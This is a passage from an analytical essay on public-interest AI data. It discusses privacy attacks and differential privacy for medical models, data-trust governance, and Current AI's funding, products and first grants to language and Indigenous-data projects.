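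The attacks failed for a large share of the records, which is why earlier studies of average risk had found these models fairly safe. But for some patients, the attacks succeeded with almost complete certainty. Patients from groups with few members in the data were especially exposed, and larger models leaked more. Knolle's hypothetical victim, much like Tisné's, is a woman who recovered from cancer, gave her data to research, and years later pays more for insurance without learning why. The attack is targeted and takes some skill, since an attacker would need access to the model, the woman's record, and computers running similar models.

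Differential privacy defends against it by adding random noise during training, so that no single patient can change the outcome much. A method satisfies differential privacy at level ε if adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.11, so an attacker can learn very little about whether a given woman took part. Stronger protection requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

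*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a different risk, which doesn't involve an attacker. The study found that training a model on a patient's past records can change its predictions about her future ones, even after her health has changed. In some cases the model seems to recognise the patient instead of the disease. Sharing her anonymised records could therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis later.

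### What this means for a breast cancer model

Tisné's example mentions only treatment outcomes and genetic data, but a model that predicts which treatment will stop a cancer from returning would need linked records for each patient. These would cover the type and stage of her tumour, its mutations and perhaps her inherited genes, the drugs she received, and whether the cancer came back over the following years. Linking these records makes them more useful but also makes patients easier to identify. An age, a date of diagnosis and a rare mutation may together fit only one woman in a region, even if her name is removed. Her genes also reveal something about her sisters, who may never have agreed to take part.

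Some evidence supports Tisné's claim that patients will share such data only if they trust the system. NDORMS, a medical research department at Oxford, ran eight focus groups with 41 British adults about sharing health data for AI. Participants feared discrimination and uses that nobody could foresee, and thought anonymisation was essential but not foolproof. They trusted universities and the National Health Service more than companies, although they minded companies less if patients clearly benefited and oversight was strict. One participant had strong reservations as an ordinary person, but as a patient would share her data with almost anyone to speed up a new treatment. The groups were too small to show how common each view is.

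The participants also wanted to be able to withdraw later. A trust or cooperative could delete a woman's records from its pool, but a model already trained on them would keep what it had learned unless its developers retrained it. Campaigners doubt that institutions respect even simpler choices. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) accuses British health researchers of working around patients' choices when they train AI on medical records.

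The arrangements differ in who would decide how the patient's data is used. A trustee could refuse an insurer's request, and could have to answer to a court if it didn't. In a cooperative, she could vote on such requests herself. A commons like UK Biobank would leave the decision to a steward, which is closest to current British policy. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how institutions should make genomic data available to approved users. Federated learning would keep her records in the hospital, but someone would still have to decide which developers could train on them.

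An open licence would remove all these protections, and nobody could recall the copies. Open Future has documented a milder case, in which developers trained facial recognition systems on photographs of people that others had shared openly.

Parliamentary debates take place in public, so "open" can mean that anyone may download, change and share the text. For cancer records, it can mean publishing a description of the data, the rules for access, the names of those given access and what they found, while the records stay closed. Tisné doesn't make this distinction in his essay. He defines openness in AI as models "freely available to use, study, modify and share" and includes open data, then asks for private access to patients' records a few paragraphs later.

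The conflict extends to the model. Letting anyone download a cancer model would fit Tisné's definition, but it would also give attackers the access that Knolle's method requires. The Nature study recommends strictly controlling who can use such models and testing the risk to individual patients before release. A public interest developer may have to choose between restricting access to its model and adding more noise, which would make the model less accurate.

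Even if contributors' data stayed perfectly secret, the collective harm that Tisné described in 2020 would remain. Suppose the model finds that women with a certain gene variant relapse twice as often. An insurer could use that finding against every woman known to have the variant, including those who never shared their data. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, a report from Maynooth University and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, make this objection to privacy technology in general. They argue that it reduces privacy to confidentiality, ignores harm to groups, and often treats powerful companies as trustworthy when they may be the threat. Few organisations besides the largest companies can afford to run privacy technology at scale.

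Their evidence comes from two products that Apple and Google abandoned. Apple planned to check users' photos for child abuse images without viewing the rest, but critics warned that governments could turn the system against political opponents. Google's advertising system relied less on tracking cookies but still let advertisers target people by their browsing. Neither case involves hospitals, which can run federated learning with a specialist company instead of a large technology company, but the point about groups applies equally to hospitals.

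Murphy and Shrishak still want engineers to use these methods, within a wider framework of rights. Tisné's call for both technology and governance fits with that, but the governance he describes in 2026 aims to win the trust of people who share data. The woman with the gene variant, who shared no data, would need the kind of protection he proposed in 2018 and 2020, a legal limit on what an insurer may do with the prediction.

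## How datasets became a Current AI priority and what it has funded

Current AI launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. At the launch, it promised to widen access to valuable local datasets, both public and private, especially in media, healthcare and education.

The core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce, AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. France contributed €100 million, according to The Next Web, or about a quarter of the total. Hugging Face, Instacart, the Norrsken Foundation, the Japanese company Sakana AI and the French company Pleias joined as "supporters". Kahn wrote in Fortune (2025) that this label suggested they had committed less. Pleias had already led the work on Common Corpus. Google, Sakana AI and Pleias all build models, so they could train on any dataset that Current AI releases openly.

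Nine countries became partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The launch announcement gives no sums for them. Some have an obvious interest in language data, since most speakers of Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin live in Nigeria and most speakers of Darija live in Morocco.

The MacArthur Foundation called the $400 million an initial investment and said the partnership aimed to raise $2.5 billion in total over five years. According to All Global News' *Google AI Partnership Launches with $400M+ Funding*, Tisné planned for the new body to make grants, incubate projects, and coordinate funders who wanted to pay for the same things. About half of the donated money would go to grants.

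Coordination could help with the free-rider problem. If a speech collection costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of ten companies, a coordinator can ask each for $100,000, and each gains $200,000. A company might still let the other nine pay and download the result for free. The coordinator can prevent this by going ahead only if all ten contribute. Foundations face a similar temptation to let someone else pay, although they count public benefits instead of profits.

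### From "data" to programmes

Granted AI, a grants directory that copies text from Current AI's website, lists ten programmes. Five of them bear directly on data.

| Programme | Planned output | Effect on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic diversity | Datasets, models and applications for underrepresented languages | Creates new data |
| Data provenance | Open platforms and global standards for reliable, transparent data | Documents data |
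| Public interest media | Collective bargaining over licences for news and other media | Opens existing work to paying developers |
| Science data | Infrastructure that makes important scientific data easier to reach | Opens existing data |
| Health and human welfare | Tests of AI in real use, and technical and community infrastructure | Checks data and prepares for its use |

Only the language programme set out to make new datasets. Language, health and auditing were the three priorities for 2025, ahead of provenance, media and science.

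Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and on what terms. Good records would help developers avoid the mistake many Dolma users make about its licence. They would also help developers respect an author's refusal, because nobody can remove a text without knowing it is in the collection.

Through its media programme, Current AI wanted outlets of any size and language to bargain together for fair payment. An AI company can easily do without one small newspaper in Slovenia, so that newspaper has little power to demand payment on its own. The company has more to lose by walking away from several hundred newspapers. But unlike an open dataset, a paid licence excludes those who can't afford it, including many of the small developers whom Tisné wants to help, unless the publishers agree to charge them less.

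The science programme comes closest to repeating the Protein Data Bank, though better infrastructure is enough only in fields where laboratories have already done the experiments.

Health is a Current AI priority, but its health programme doesn't closely match Tisné's breast cancer example. The programme planned to study how AI affects patients in practice and to invest in what hospitals and communities need before they can use it safely. That could include validating data, but the programme's description doesn't mention pooling patients' records or training a model on them.

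### A wider strategy under Ayah Bdeir

For most of its first year Current AI had no permanent leader. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May and a search for the first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, according to Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, the transcript of her interview with Hala Hanna for MIT's Solve initiative. Bdeir told Hanna that Current AI was a technology company, a philanthropy and a government organisation at once, which made it complicated to run.

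She described the strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants to outside developers, builds technology with partners, and connects scattered projects into a movement. Its mission is to assemble an open "stack", meaning all the layers an AI product needs, from hardware to applications. Data, which was listed first at the launch, is one part of that stack.

Bdeir's interest in data began differently from Tisné's. In 2024 she asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast during Ramadan. The image showed orange hummus and small, nearly empty plates, but no water for people who had not drunk all day. She spent much of the day trying to work out why, and blamed training images that reflected Western and colonial ideas of the Arab world. At Current AI she started a grant programme called Culture Preservation to support AI that enriches cultures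 instead of flattening them.

Tisné mainly complains that useful data is missing or locked away, but the iftar flyer shows that a model can also learn from plentiful data that misrepresents its subject. More pictures of the same kind would not have fixed the flyer, but better pictures or better descriptions might have, because image generators learn from pictures paired with text. The Institute for Worldmaking, a cultural research lab, examines such descriptions through FAHRAS, a public database. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking (IWM)*, the database traces how major institutions acquire and describe futurist work by Arab artists, or leave it out.

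Bdeir told Hanna that people outside Silicon Valley need access to technology if it is to suit their lives, that AI grew out of open source work, and that nobody can properly examine a faulty system if it is closed. These arguments for openness also have little to do with a shortage of data, and she doubts they will persuade governments to pay. She said openness sells at the moment because governments fear depending on American companies and the political decisions that affect those companies. That fear could make open models and computing easier to fund than a speech collection in a small language, which does little to make a government less dependent on American suppliers.

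### A device, a map and a chatbot

The first product was Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI made it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit, and they unveiled it at India's AI summit in February 2026. A farmer with no signal could ask it aloud, in her own language, about a sick plant. The models run on the device, so her question doesn't have to leave it.

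Rest of World reported that the two partners planned to publish the full designs and instructions so that anyone could write applications for the device or load other models onto it. Asianet Newsable describes the VYOMA Innovation Challenge, a follow-up competition that builds on the device.

Suno Sutra fits Tisné's preference for small models with specific uses. It also fits his view that public data comes first, because Bhashini had spent years collecting text and speech in Indian languages, partly by asking the public to contribute recordings. The Indian state funded that collection, while Current AI helped bring the results of such work to users. How much the device helps farmers depends on how well it handles regional accents, noise and farming vocabulary, which can't be judged from a list of 22 languages.

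Current AI published the Open Source AI Gap Map at the start of July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). The map is a guide to existing open source AI, meant to help funders find the missing pieces. Current AI considers existing open source AI strong but "fragmented, duplicative, and hard to see as a coherent whole" (quoted in The Living Library, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). According to the research blog beSpacific, the map surveys 24,626 projects and describes 421 in depth: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Current AI assesses projects on how open, capable and widely used they are.

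Datasets make up 12 percent of the detailed entries. The map's makers drew on projects known to open source experts and Hugging Face, and a survey of existing projects cannot count datasets nobody has made, so this figure doesn't measure the shortage Tisné describes. The scoring also suits some datasets badly. A speech collection in a language with 500 speakers will never be widely used, and a cancer database with sensible access controls would probably score poorly on openness. Funders who relied on the scores alone could overlook both.

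Alpha Chat, an open source chatbot, followed in Geneva later that month. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks from parts they already had. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* says it runs on Apertus, a model the Swiss university helped develop. Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations. Users can see which tools it is using and how much energy those tools have consumed, and can delete all their data with one click.

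The speed of the work supports Tisné's argument that good models are becoming off-the-shelf parts. It also shows how much such projects depend on earlier data work, because Apertus's developers had spent far longer than seven weeks gathering and filtering text in more than 1,000 languages. Alpha Chat adds no dataset, and the agreement Current AI announced with Sakana AI, one of its supporters, does not specifically promise one. The two plan a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models neglect.

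### The first grants

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The Kenyan grantee, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, is working on datasets for more than 50 African languages. Current AI also funded offline tools for Indigenous communities in the Amazon and tools for auditing AI systems. The Next Web's description of the projects doesn't mention patient records or scientific data.

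The grants equal 0.8 percent of the $400 million that funders committed, or 1.6 percent of the half meant for grants. Granted AI lists the $400 million as five-year funding. If Current AI had spent it evenly, it would have spent about $113 million by July 2026.

The $400 million was promised, and some of it may not have been available to spend. Governments often pay in yearly instalments that depend on their budgets, and foundations may release money only as a project reaches agreed stages. Donors can also reserve their contributions for particular purposes, or give computing time and staff instead of cash. Neither the launch announcement nor the MacArthur Foundation's statement breaks the total down by donor or year, so the percentage doesn't show how much Current AI could have spent but chose not to. The percentage also leaves out the cost of the device, the map, the chatbot and the staff.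 Still, $3.2 million is a small start for an organisation that its founder presented as a remedy for missing public data.

Fundraising appears to have slowed as well. The Next Web put total commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, about the same as at the launch. To reach $2.5 billion by February 2030, Current AI would need nearly $600 million in new commitments a year. The MacArthur Foundation wrote that Current AI aims to "raise" the $2.5 billion, but The Next Web says "mobilise", which could also cover money that other funders spend on joint projects without passing it through Current AI.

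The Masakhane African Languages Hub's other work includes a jointly funded call for proposals, LINGUA Africa, which it opened in 2026 with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. iAfrica reported that each project could receive up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits. The hub says the call drew more than 800 applications. Microsoft says the 26 winners' projects cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers and signers.

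If every winner received the maximum, the cash would come to $6.5 million, about twice Current AI's entire first round. The credits would be worth another $10.4 million, so much of a headline sum may not be money that a project can use to pay people to record and transcribe speech. The number of applicants suggests that many African teams have plans but lack funding, as Tisné's argument implies, although some wanted to build models or applications, which the call also supported.

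LINGUA Africa and Current AI's grant each involve more than 50 African languages, but many of these may be the same, so adding the two figures could count some languages twice. Masakhane also has several funders, so Current AI deserves credit only for what its own money adds.

### Open licences and community control

Microsoft says LINGUA Africa requires all its projects to contribute openly licensed resources, with documentation and governance that let others reuse them. Current AI's Amazon grant, by contrast, supports tools that work offline so that Indigenous communities can keep their data inside their territory.

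If researchers or a company misuse recordings, a community that has kept the data local can refuse further access and stop the work, whereas after an open release it can only object. People may therefore be more willing to record stories or describe medicinal plants when they know the recordings will stay with them.

Fewer people benefit when a community keeps its recordings to itself. A linguist elsewhere can't use them to study a related language, and outside researchers can't check a model trained on them. The data is also no longer a public good. Tisné's case for open datasets therefore doesn't justify the grant, but another argument might, such as the community's right to decide what happens to its knowledge.

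Some groups have tried terms between these extremes. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language and keeps them under a licence that requires any use to benefit Māori. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped create for African data, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere. Unlike Harvard's rules for its scanned books, such a licence could let a small company in Nairobi sell a reading app while requiring a large American company to give something in return.

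Bdeir criticizes the big companies for building multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". Her example is the Bible, which missionaries translated into many Indigenous languages. Developers have used some of those translations as training data before the communities agreed. For languages with hardly any other text, the translations are also a poor sample of how people speak. Current AI's approach is to build with the communities and keep the data local.

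A community in the Amazon may have an assembly that can consent for everyone, but nobody can consent on behalf of 31 million Igbo speakers, some of whom will want their language in every commercial product as soon as possible. A project can ask each person it records for consent, but the resulting model will affect everyone who speaks the language. Tisné identified this collective problem in 2020. Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data, and she sees working on that question as part of the grants' purpose.

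Bdeir is less concerned than Tisné about size. The Next Web quotes her on whether $3.2 million could make a difference: "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm". Her view is reasonable for an Amazonian language with a few hundred speakers, since a tool that all of them use is a success. It is harder to reconcile with her own *Biography*, which presents Current AI as proof that public interest AI can exist "at scale". In February 2026, Tisné faulted data trusts and similar arrangements because few if any had grown large enough to matter. By that standard, a local archive in the Amazon would matter only if other communities could copy its rules and tools, even if they never shared its data.
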